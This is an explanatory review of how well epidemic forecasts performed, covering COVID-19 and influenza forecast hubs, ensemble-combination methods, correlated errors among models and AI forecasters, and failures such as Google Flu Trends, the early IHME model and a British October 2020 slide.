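Deaths are easier to predict because they lag infections, but this lag also makes the forecasts less useful. By the time forecasts show deaths rising, many of the people who will die are already infected and some are in hospital. Hospitalisation forecasts may be a better compromise. Lopez and colleagues point to accurate forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations in France, where the models generally used local case reports.

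### Turning points

The death forecasts performed well on average, but they too were unreliable when the epidemic changed quickly. Cramer and colleagues examined four waves and found that models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In the North Dakota and Florida waves, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95% but were very wide. The ensemble's four-week forecasts had their largest average error in early December 2020, during the winter surge, and 15 of the 26 other models did better that week.

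To assess case forecasts, Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks in each state into rising, peak, falling and trough, using estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Most models scored worse in rising and falling weeks than in peaks and troughs. The researchers also checked whether forecasts got the direction right. They counted a forecast as predicting an increase if its whole 50% interval was above the latest count, which implies at least a 75% chance of an increase. These predictions were most common for weeks when cases were peaking and growth was about to stop.

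Extrapolation explains much of this. A model that continues the current trend will be right in most weeks, because most weeks resemble the ones before, but it will be wrong when the trend changes. Plank and colleagues acknowledge that their own models cannot predict a trend before it starts to appear in the data.

Overconfidence worsened many teams' scores. Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline, which always predicts a flat trend, beat most teams even in weeks when cases were rising or falling, and only because its prediction intervals were wider. Those teams would have scored better with wider intervals.

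Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect forecaster. Evaluators identify the rising weeks afterwards, and honest forecasts tend to look too low in weeks chosen for their high outcomes, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose cases rise in a quarter of all weeks and a calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals miss only in those weeks. The misses would be 5% of all outcomes but 20% of outcomes in rising weeks, so the intervals would cover only 80% of outcomes in those weeks. Coverage could be much lower in a single bad week, because forecasts for neighbouring states tend to miss together. But it would still be 95% over the whole period, and nearly all the case models fell short of that, so hindsight may exaggerate the failure at turning points but does not fully explain it.

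A health department usually considers opening a surge ward when admissions are rising. At that point, a model's average coverage over the past year will probably overstate how reliable its intervals are.

### The German and Polish forecasts

Researchers who evaluate forecasts after the fact can choose dates and measures that make the forecasts look good. To prevent this, a German and Polish forecast hub registered its evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before it began collecting the forecasts it would score. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) covers the first ten weeks, with forecasts from 13 teams. As in the United States, models did better against the baseline for deaths than for cases. Several beat it for deaths up to three or four weeks ahead, but almost none meaningfully beat it for cases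 beyond one or two weeks.

The models' forecasts often differed widely. On 19 October, forecasts of German cases ranged from a return to the lower numbers of previous weeks to exponential growth. Several models correctly predicted an increase, but in early November cases levelled off, probably because of a partial lockdown and new testing rules. Many models, including the ensemble, continued to predict growth. A forecast that combined the judgements of experts and non-experts adapted faster, perhaps because people could account for the restrictions before they affected case counts. But two models that did not account for the restrictions also adapted quickly.

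The German death forecasts showed that total case counts can be a misleading early signal of deaths. When total cases levelled off in November, several models predicted that deaths would too. But cases were still rising among the oldest people, who were the most likely to die, and most models did not account for age. In the last week of the study, most models seriously underestimated the increase in deaths.

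*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) followed 15 models from January to April 2021, when the more contagious Alpha variant ended a long decline in cases. German scientists knew that Alpha was spreading, but they had too few representative samples to tell how fast. Most models did not predict the upturn before it appeared in the case counts. On 1 March, two of the teams forecasting for Germany added the variant to their models, and one of these models went from the most optimistic forecast to the most pessimistic.

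Only one model predicted an upturn in Germany as early as 15 February. Earlier in the decline, it had also predicted upturns that never came, so its success may have been due more to a tendency to predict upturns than to skill.

The best evidence that a model can anticipate a turning point comes from Poland. Cases there peaked in the week ending 3 April. Two Polish models that simulated individual people predicted the peak quite well, while most others predicted continued growth. The two teams later explained that they had expected the government to tighten restrictions, which it did on 27 March, and also considered the season. This was only one peak, but it suggests that forecasters need information about what causes a turning point, because case counts show it too late.

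Over both periods, the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. The ensemble also did not beat the baseline at four weeks. Its intervals for deaths contained close to the stated share of outcomes.

### Influenza and later winters

COVID-19 was a new disease, so forecasters had little history to learn from. Influenza returns most years, but rapid changes cause problems for its forecasters too. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second.

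In the second season, the FluSight ensemble had 23% less error than the baseline, and its 95% intervals contained 81% of outcomes. But coverage varied widely from week to week. The intervals contained the outcome in only 29% of states and territories in the worst week for one-week forecasts, and in only 15% in the worst week for four-week forecasts. The one-week low came in late November 2022, as flu admissions climbed steeply towards a peak in early December. The season had started unusually early, and the teams had little past data on admissions because hospitals had been required to report them only since February 2022. These conditions made forecasting harder, but an official may well face similar ones in the next unusual season.

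The pattern also appeared in England, though less severely. According to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, 90% prediction intervals for flu admissions usually contained more than 90% of outcomes, but that share fell in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control started the RespiCast forecast hub in 2023. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers two winters of forecasts of flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries. The ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks. Its prediction intervals were broadly reliable but tended to be too narrow, particularly in some countries. Its advantage shrank in certain weeks, and the likely causes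 listed in the paper include the course of the epidemic, noisy data, reporting delays and fewer teams taking part. These results support using ensembles, but they are weaker evidence about turning points than the US case forecasts.

New Zealand's 2025 winter programme had the opposite problem, with intervals that were too wide. Plank and colleagues forecast COVID-19, flu and RSV up to 28 days ahead, and their 95% intervals contained between 97.7% and 99.6% of outcomes. Overconfidence is common in epidemic forecasting, but these results show that it is not inevitable. The extra width helped when COVID-19 began to rise, because most outcomes still fell inside the intervals even though the early forecasts were too low. But it also made some forecasts less informative, and the interval for daily RSV admissions almost always included zero.

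The forecasts were still least accurate when the growth rate changed quickly. Gradual peaks also made the test easier than it might have been. A new flu variant kept cases unusually high into November and December, but most of that activity came after the programme had ended for the season.

Plank and colleagues also compared their trend model's real-time estimates from the winter with its later estimates from the complete data. In late July, the real-time estimates showed COVID-19 cases falling faster than they really were. The researchers then reran the model on the final data, but only up to the dates available at the time. This showed that incomplete reports had pushed the original estimates down, because hospitals and laboratories were still adding cases from the most recent days. An evaluation that uses only final data would miss this source of error.

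### Whether the type of model matters

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) uses the longest record, ten seasons of flu forecasts, to compare four types of model: statistical models, mechanistic models that represent how a disease spreads, machine learning models and hybrids. No type was consistently best, so a model's type gives officials little help in deciding how far to trust its forecasts. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning models in the six seasons before the pandemic, when teams forecast doctor visits for flu-like illness. That advantage was no longer consistent in the four later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions.

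The CDC's ensemble was among the best forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, although the relationship was statistically significant in only four seasons. Experience may have improved their models, but weaker teams may also have been more likely to drop out. An official can infer little about a forecast's accuracy from knowing that it comes from a machine learning model. The model's scores over several seasons would be more informative, especially those from weeks when admissions were changing fast.

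## Why do combined forecasts do better, and what do they fail to fix?

Ensembles beat most of the models they combined, both in the pandemic and in later flu seasons. Part of the reason is that when some forecasts are too high and others too low, averaging them cancels some of the error. Suppose two models forecast 180 and 240 admissions, and the actual number is 200. The models miss by 20 and 40, but their average, 210, misses by only 10. If they had forecast 220 and 240, both too high, they would still have missed by 20 and 40, but their average would have missed by 30.

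*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of the members around their average. In both examples the members' average squared error is 1,000. Disagreement removes 900 of this in the first example but only 100 in the second. By this measure, an average can never do worse than its members do on average, but it can do worse than the best of them. In the second example, the model that forecast 220 beat the ensemble, but nobody would have known beforehand which model to pick.

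### How a hub builds its ensemble

Forecast hubs combine whole distributions, which teams submit as lists of quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, so the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% interval. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected 23 quantiles for each forecast of deaths. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) explains how the hub combined them. For a given state and future week, the hub took the median of the teams' values at each of the 23 levels, and those medians formed the ensemble forecast.

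Suppose five teams give 97.5% quantiles of 230, 245, 260, 280 and 4,000 hospital admissions. The mean is 1,003, but the median is 260 and would be the same if the fifth team had submitted 400,000.

Teams did submit forecasts this extreme, because of software errors, bad assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021, Ohio reported a large spike of deaths that had mostly happened earlier, and some forecasts for the state then differed by orders of magnitude. The hub had switched from means to medians in July 2020. Ray and colleagues found that the two methods scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly.

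An unusual forecast also has little effect on the median, even when it is right. When new waves of cases began, at most two models accurately predicted the growth. In July 2021 only one model predicted the rapid rise of the Delta wave, too few to shift the median of many forecasts. Screening out unusual forecasts beforehand would not solve this, because the few successful forecasts of the Omicron wave looked much like earlier forecasts of explosive growth that never came.

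### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

A hub could also take the mean at each quantile or average the probabilities that the models give to each outcome. The choice greatly affects the width of the intervals. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two bell-shaped forecasts. Model A is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and model B on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The table gives the combined 95% intervals and adds a case in which B is centred on 200.

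| Method | B centred on 120 | B centred on 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the quantiles | 95 to 125 | 135 to 165 |
| Average the probabilities | 84 to 128 | 84 to 208 |

Averaging quantiles gives an interval as wide as the models' intervals are on average, however far apart the models are. In the last column, it produces a confident forecast of 135 to 165, a range to which both models assign almost no probability. Averaging probabilities gives a forecast whose variance is the average variance of the models plus the variance of their centres, so the interval widens as the models move apart. Taking the median at each quantile behaves more like averaging quantiles, and Ray and colleagues found that the width of the hub's intervals usually ranked near the middle of its members' widths.

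*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* attributes the difference to an assumption about why models disagree. Averaging quantiles assumes the disagreement is noise around one true forecast, while averaging probabilities assumes each model gives a distinct forecast that could turn out to be correct. When some models predict that a wave will peak next week and others predict that it will keep growing, the second assumption seems much closer to the truth.

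Shandross and colleagues tested the methods on two seasons of US flu forecasts, from 2021 to 2023:

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 96% | 57% | 0.73 |
| Median of quantiles | 81% | 48% | 0.80 |
| Mean of quantiles | 78% | 46% | 0.84 |

Averaging probabilities gave the best 95% coverage and weighted interval score (WIS), but one of the two seasons had an unusually early and large peak, which favoured wide intervals. The quantile methods were more robust in the milder season. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* also points out that teams submit only quantiles, so a hub must reconstruct each team's full distribution before averaging probabilities.

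### What shared errors cost

None of these methods can remove an error that all the models make. Suppose n forecasts have errors that average zero, each with variance s, and every pair of errors has correlation r. Adding the errors together gives n variances of s and n(n − 1) covariances of rs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average forecast's error:

variance = s(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of 20 uncorrelated forecasts has a variance of 0.05s. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.525s, slightly worse than the 0.5s from averaging two independent forecasts. Adding more forecasts hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below rs, which is 0.5s in this example. Averaging helps even less when the mean error is not zero. If every model's forecast is 50 admissions too low, the average is also 50 too low.

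In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) measured these correlations for a subset of the COVID-19 hub's case models from July 2020 to December 2022 and found an average of about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups by similarity, the average correlation within groups was 0.82. With four groups, it was 0.91. They conclude that the hub had a few families of models rather than dozens of independent views.

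Dudley and Eisenberg also use a toy example to show how much independence could help. They suppose that 28 models have independent errors, each only 5% below the baseline's. They divide 0.95 by 28 and conclude that the ensemble's error would be 97% below the baseline's. This is a mistake, because averaging independent errors divides the variance by 28 but the typical error only by the square root of 28, or about 5.3. The correct improvement is about 82%.

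The corrected formula closely matches the real ensemble's error. The hub's median death model had 0.87 times the baseline's absolute error. For 28 such models with a correlation of 0.60, the formula gives an ensemble error of about 0.68 times the baseline's, and the observed figure was 0.66. The match is partly luck, since the correlation comes from case forecasts and the errors from death forecasts, but it suggests that shared error explains most of the gap between the hub's actual performance and the ideal.

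Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a new variant causes errors in every model at once. But Dudley and Eisenberg also blame the narrow range of methods and data that the teams used. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, found a shared error that modellers could fix. They multiplied forecasts by a factor that shrinks as the predicted numbers add up, to reflect that an epidemic runs out of people to infect. When they applied this to the COVID-19 hub's ensemble on past data from June 2021 to May 2023, accuracy improved by 5.2% overall and by 10% before and during peaks. One simple correction would probably not have helped so much if the members' errors around peaks had cancelled out.

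### Does weighting by past performance help?

Weighting all models equally seems wasteful when some have much better records. Ray and colleagues tested "trained" ensembles, which weight models by their past scores. Their main version took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight. For deaths, it beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week because a few models were consistently good. The hub adopted it in November 2021.

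For cases, the trained ensemble did worse in the prospective test. The only model that had predicted the Delta wave had the best score by a wide margin, so the ensemble gave it more weight. By then the wave was slowing, but the model continued to predict growth, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Something similar happened with another model in the Omicron wave. Limiting any one model to 20% or 30% of the weight would have reduced the damage, according to a later test on past data. In Europe, the trained ensembles did worse than the simple median for both cases and deaths.

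The evidence from flu forecasts is no more conclusive. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared six trained ensembles with the CDC's untrained median. Three used weighted medians and three used weighted means, with weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. The scores below are relative to the untrained median, not to a baseline, so a score under 1 means training helped.

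| Forecasts | Season | Best trained ensemble | Worst trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 2022–23 | 0.97 (median, 4 or 6 weeks) | 3.59 (mean, 6 weeks) |
| National | 2023–24 | 0.91 (median, 6 weeks) | 1.11 (median, 4 weeks) |
| National | 2024–25 | 0.80 (mean, 2 weeks) | 1.08 (median, 6 weeks) |
| State | 2022–23 | 0.87 (median, 2 weeks) | 0.95 (mean, 4 weeks) |
| State | 2023–24 | 0.94 (mean, 6 weeks) | 1.03 (median, 4 weeks) |
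| State | 2024–25 | 0.96 (median, 2 weeks) | 1.04 (mean, 6 weeks) |

A trained ensemble did best every time, but the CDC would have had to choose which one to use before the season. The 2023–24 winner was the worst of the six in 2024–25, both nationally and for the states. The best argument for training is that both two-week versions beat the untrained median for the states in all three seasons, though by only 2% to 4% in the last two. Frutos and colleagues prefer the untrained median until one trained method does better consistently.

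Equal weights tend to work better when records are short, because unequal weights have to be estimated from past performance. Suppose two models have independent errors with the same variance, s. Equal weights give an ensemble variance of 0.5s. If one model gets 80% of the weight because it was lucky in the training weeks, the variance rises to 0.68s, an increase of 36%. If one model instead has half the error variance of the other, the best possible weights reduce the ensemble's variance by only 11% compared with equal weights. Telling luck from skill takes a long record, and 12 weeks may cover only one phase of one wave. Flu teams also change their models from year to year, so Frutos and colleagues could not carry weights over between seasons. *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* tries to avoid the problem by learning weights from simulated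 outbreaks, which only helps if the simulations resemble the next epidemic.

A hub also has to decide what to reward. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) scored 22 models on four-week death forecasts for 49 states in 2021. It used Cooke's classical model, a method for weighting human experts. The method checks whether outcomes fell between a forecaster's quantiles as often as they should; for example, 20% should fall between the 5% and 25% quantiles. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the forecaster's stated probabilities were right. A forecaster's weight depends on this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow its forecasts are. Because calibration scores vary far more than the measure of narrowness, a forecaster with narrow but poorly calibrated forecasts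 gets almost no weight.

Models with accurate central estimates often had poor estimates of uncertainty. Of the four models with the best central estimates, only one was among the best on uncertainty, and two were in the bottom third. Only six of the 22 models had a median calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a forecaster as statistically inaccurate, and five of those six had the least informative forecasts. An official who chooses a model because its central estimates have been close may therefore get intervals that are much too narrow.

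Colonna and colleagues then compared three ensembles. The one with Cooke's weights passed the calibration test in all 49 states, while the CDC's median failed in 12. An equal average of the models' probabilities failed in almost three-quarters of the states, so equal averaging is not a safe default, even though it worked well for flu. The test favoured Cooke's weights, because they came from the same 2021 outcomes that the researchers used to score the ensemble. The CDC's median also had a higher typical score than the Cooke-weighted ensemble on a measure that combined calibration and narrowness.

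### When AI forecasters agree

Suppose a health department asks a language model 20 times for the chance that admissions will exceed 200, and every answer is between 28% and 33%. The answers are consistent, but they could all be wrong. Averaging them reduces the random variation between answers, but it doesn't correct errors in the model that affect all 20. Separate systems may also share errors if they were trained on the same hospital data, or if one language model wrote all their code.

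Switching to another company's model may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro concludes that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one.

That figure overstates the problem, because the models' errors all depend partly on the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses, and their stated probabilities vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro's stronger evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. Averaging them would leave a bias of about 11 points.

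Multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty, because researchers can check whether models that are wrong choose the *same* wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that erred on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Legal questions are not forecasts, and models may agree on a wrong answer simply because it is tempting, but these results are a reason to be cautious about majority votes.

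A model adds more to a combined forecast when its errors differ from those of the other models. Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five AI models, using 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. The best combination used four of the models. Removing Grok 4, which ranked third on its own, lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because other models could replace them. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on.

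Learned weights may also work better for language models than for epidemic models, because developers can test language models on many separate questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) used 160 older questions to learn weights for 15 language models, then tested the weights on 94 newer questions. The weighted forecasts beat every individual model and every simple average. But a model's past record can overstate its skill. The largest models' advantage over small ones was 35.8% on the original set of questions and only 8.9% on questions resolved after all the models' training data ended, probably because some models had already seen the answers to earlier questions.

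An official who receives a panel of AI forecasts should therefore ask how strongly the forecasters' past errors correlate, rather than rely on the number of forecasters. By the formula above, combining five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 gives an error variance of 0.36s, lower than the 0.525s from combining 20 forecasters with a correlation of 0.5. The errors should come from forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known, for the same places and weeks, with separate figures for weeks when admissions were rising.

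Correlations between forecasters' errors will never be close to zero, because every forecaster misses some of the same surprises. The fairest comparison is the correlation among human-built models over the same weeks. The official can also ask how much adding the AI forecasts would have improved the existing hub ensemble. Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to publish this figure for each model. They also suggest publishing error correlations, but warn that these change over time. If a supplier cannot provide these figures, the official should count the whole panel as one forecast.

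## What went wrong in the best-known failures?

An ensemble limits the damage from one bad model only if officials use the ensemble. In three well-known failures, a single model or curve got most of the attention: Google's estimates of flu from search queries, an American projection of COVID-19 deaths in spring 2020, and a chart that British officials showed on television that October. The technical causes differed, but each time somebody could have caught the error by comparing the model's numbers with published data, without seeing how the model worked.

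### Google Flu Trends

The CDC tracks flu by the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness. Its first figure for a week comes out six days after the week ends, and late reports can change it for weeks afterwards. Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, tried to estimate the same share from searches as soon as the week ended. Estimating the present in this way is called nowcasting, and it ought to be easier than predicting the future.

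According to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013), Google built Flu Trends by automatically comparing the 50 million most common search queries with CDC data from 2003 to 2007 and keeping the 45 that matched best. A regression then converted the frequency of those queries into an estimated share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Google did not publish the 45 queries, so people who used the estimates could not check which searches they were based on.

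Google's flu model first failed in spring 2009, when a new H1N1 virus reached the United States. The CDC's figure peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits, but Google's estimate peaked at 1.5% and captured only 3% of the illness above the normal seasonal level. Google rebuilt the model that autumn. In the winter of 2012–13, the new version's estimate was too high, peaking at 10.6% when the true peak was 6.1%, and it peaked three weeks late.

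*Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness* (Schneider, van Gool and colleagues, 2020) puts the overestimate of the peak higher, at more than 140%. But Google's peak of 10.6% is 74% above the CDC's peak of 6.1%, and *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014) also gives 74%. The larger figure may come from comparing the two series in the week when Google's estimate peaked, three weeks after the real epidemic did. A CDC figure of about 4.4% for that week would produce an error of 140%.

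Google's developers had judged the model by its correlation with the CDC's data, which measures whether two series rise and fall together and ignores whether their levels agree. By that measure both failures looked like successes. R², the squared correlation, was 0.91 nationally during the wave that the model missed and 0.90 in the winter that it exaggerated. Over longer periods, Olson and colleagues found that the original model's fit did get worse, especially for smaller areas:

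| Area | R² in the fitting period | R² afterwards, to August 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 |

When Google rebuilt the model, it replaced the published history with estimates from the new version. These estimates captured 94% of the excess illness in the spring wave, which the original model had missed. Anyone checking the record later would have needed an archive of the original estimates to see the failure.

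The best-known diagnosis of Google Flu Trends is *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). It argues that when 50 million search queries are tested against only 1,152 data points, some will match by chance or because they peak in winter. The developers had already removed queries about high school basketball for this reason. The resulting model partly detected winter rather than flu, which would explain why it missed a wave in spring. The paper also blames changes to Google's own search engine. Once it began to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, flu searches could rise without a rise in illness. From August 2011 the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

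Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that the service deserved a better reputation. Most earlier evaluations had compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, which were not yet available when the estimates came out. A fairer comparison is with the CDC's first release, which also contains errors. Excluding 2012–13, Google's average squared error was 2.5 times that of the first release (about 1.6 times after taking square roots), but its estimates arrived nearly a week earlier. Kandula and Shaman then corrected each Google estimate using the previous three weeks of Google and CDC data. This cut the squared error by 44% overall, to below that of the first release, and by 80% in 2012–13.

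The reply is convincing for ordinary winters but not for 2012–13, when Google's squared error was 33 times that of the CDC's first release. An 80% cut would still leave Google's error six or seven times the CDC's.

Comparing Google's estimates with a simple baseline would have exposed the problem. Martin and colleagues used the CDC's first figure for the previous week as the estimate for the current one. Over 2010–13 this gave a total squared error of 17.0, compared with 177.4 for Google. They then adjusted last week's CDC figure by 0.65 times the percentage change in Google's estimate. If the CDC had reported 4% and Google's estimate rose by 20%, the corrected estimate would be 4.52%. This reduced the total squared error to 12.1, so the searches contained useful information about the direction of change, even though the level was wrong. When they fitted the multiplier only to data from before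 the bad winter, they got 0.66, so Google could have made the correction in time.

Google took more than nine months after the 2013 peak to release a recalibrated model, and it closed the service in 2015. The evaluations do not identify any specific official decision that the errors made worse. But researchers had begun to use the estimates in their own forecasting models, which risked spreading the errors more widely.

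Search data can still be useful if modellers keep updating the model. Schneider and colleagues simulated a Dutch model that reselected its search terms every week of the 2017–18 flu season. Its average error was 1.4 cases per 10,000 people. The season peaked at about 17 cases per 10,000, however, and the model's largest error, 6.4, came at that peak.

### The early IHME model

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, began publishing forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospital demand for every US state on 26 March 2020. It projected 81,114 deaths over four months, with an interval of 38,242 to 162,106. Nautilus' *Be wary of a model that shows a decline in COVID-19 deaths* (2020) pointed to the exactness of its single-day predictions, such as 2,271 deaths on 15 April.

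In April IHME lowered its forecast of total deaths to 60,308. On 4 May IHME (2020) raised it to nearly 135,000, citing rising mobility and the easing of restrictions. The official count passed 150,000 in late July, which was just inside the first interval but two and a half times the April figure.

The IHME model assumed that daily deaths in each place would rise and fall roughly along a bell curve, rather than simulating infection. It estimated the curve's height, timing and steepness from deaths so far, the dates of distancing measures and the curves of places hit earlier. In *Caution Warranted*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) objected that this approach had no epidemiological basis and assumed that distancing worked equally well everywhere. Hubei, the Chinese province where the pandemic began, supplied the most complete curve, but few places could match its restrictions. KQED, however,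 quoted IHME's Theo Vos as saying that the institute was growing more confident in the shape of the curve.

A bell curve has to return to zero, so the model could not produce a long plateau or a second wave. Its uncertainty also shrank for dates further ahead, when it should have grown. In March it forecast that US deaths would fall below 10 a day between 31 May and 6 June, a one-week window for an event more than two months away. In early June the country was still recording several hundred deaths a day. Jewell and colleagues report that the model's New York forecast rose by 52% in three days, from 10,243 deaths on 27 March to 15,546 on 30 March, while its uncertainty interval narrowed by a third.

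*Projections for first-wave COVID-19 deaths across the US using social-distancing measures* (Woody, Tec and colleagues, 2020) traced the overconfidence to a statistical mistake. IHME fitted its curve to cumulative deaths and calculated its intervals as if each day's error were independent of the last. But today's total is yesterday's total plus one day's deaths. If daily deaths vary independently and by the same amount, the totals for days 20 and 21 have a correlation of √(20/21), or about 0.98. Each total therefore added little new evidence, and treating the errors as independent made the intervals too narrow.

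Woody and colleagues, who included some of Austin's forecasters, built a rival model that fitted daily deaths instead. In a 13-day test in April, its 95% intervals contained 98% of outcomes. Its average error was 13.2 deaths a day, compared with 22.8 for IHME's model. The rival model also used mobile phone data, so the lower error may not be due to the statistical correction.

Users could see the mistake's effect in the forecasts without finding the mistake itself. Statisticians compared IHME's state forecasts with reported deaths from 29 March to 2 April, the first week after the launch. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) reports that they found the 95% intervals contained between 27% and 51% of the daily counts. Woody and colleagues give 27% for forecasts made only one day ahead. In *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19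 Modeling*, Lee, Do and colleagues (2022) say that the outcomes fell outside the intervals 70% of the time. That figure is close to the worst of these results and should not be read as the average.

Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, defends the IHME model, arguing that critics mistook a conditional projection for a forecast. IHME had assumed that states would adopt strict distancing and maintain it, and many did not. This may excuse the underestimate of summer deaths, but not the misses one day ahead. People who died in early April had typically caught the virus about three weeks earlier, so no later change in policy could have affected the count.

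A White House briefing cited the model. Some critics think its optimistic forecasts encouraged leaders to reopen too soon, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster*. This is hard to establish because many of those leaders already wanted to reopen.

Hawaii was considering whether to turn its convention centre into an acute care facility, and IHME's model predicted a surge that would overwhelm the state's hospitals. Lee and colleagues, several of whom worked on the state's response, explain that Hawaii had recorded fewer than five deaths, and that for such states IHME used the ratio of hospital admissions to deaths from the seven US locations with the most cases. A local team instead ran a basic epidemic model with Hawaiian data, which showed no surge in that period. The state had restricted air and sea travel early, which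 had slowed transmission. Officials did not convert the convention centre, and the surge never came. On 17 April IHME itself listed Hawaii among the states that might be able to relax distancing first.

Lee and colleagues put much of the blame on the borrowed ratio, which the model multiplied by a forecast of deaths to estimate the number of beds. With so few deaths in Hawaii, the model had to base that forecast mostly on other places too. Officials could have discovered this by asking which inputs came from Hawaii. The local model's success is only one case, but it cost little and saved the state millions of dollars.

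IHME later replaced the curve with models that simulated transmission. Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) report in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* that IHME's third version was the most accurate of seven models in one comparison. An institution's name is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, because IHME's bad and good results came from different models.

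### The British slide of 31 October 2020

On 31 October 2020 the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, presented slides before the prime minister announced a second national lockdown. One slide showed several winter scenarios for deaths in England if policy and behaviour did not change. The highest curve, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, reached about 4,000 deaths a day in early December.

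According to Reaction's *What’s all the fuss about?*, modellers had drawn up the scenario on 9 October. By the time of the press conference, three weeks of it had already happened. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, read the value for 1 November off each curve:

| Source | Deaths in England on 1 November |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 |
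| Imperial College London | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 266 |
| University of Warwick | 234 |
| Actual average | just over 200 |

Two of the curves were close, but the one that made headlines was about five times too high. Cambridge's modellers had been lowering their own regular forecasts. On 12 October they expected 588 deaths on 30 October, and on 21 October they expected 324 on 31 October. On 28 October, three days before officials showed the slide, they expected 241 on 5 November.

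The wrong starting point matters because epidemics grow by multiplication. Hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days at the time. If deaths had kept doubling at that rate from 1,000 a day on 1 November, they would have reached 4,000 a day 34 days later, in early December. Starting from 200 a day, they would have taken about 73 days, until mid-January. An outdated starting point alone could therefore move the date by nearly six weeks, although this calculation ignores any slowing of the epidemic.

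Neil Ferguson of Imperial College said in Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that the figure came from preliminary work on a new "reasonable worst case", a deliberately pessimistic planning scenario. The scenario assumed that each infected person would infect 1.3 to 1.5 others and that local restrictions would have almost no effect. Ferguson added that newer six-week projections allowed for the restrictions but still showed the second wave exceeding the first in hospital demand and deaths. In the same collection, James Naismith of the University of Oxford said that even the most optimistic models predicted around 500 deaths a day within two to three weeks.

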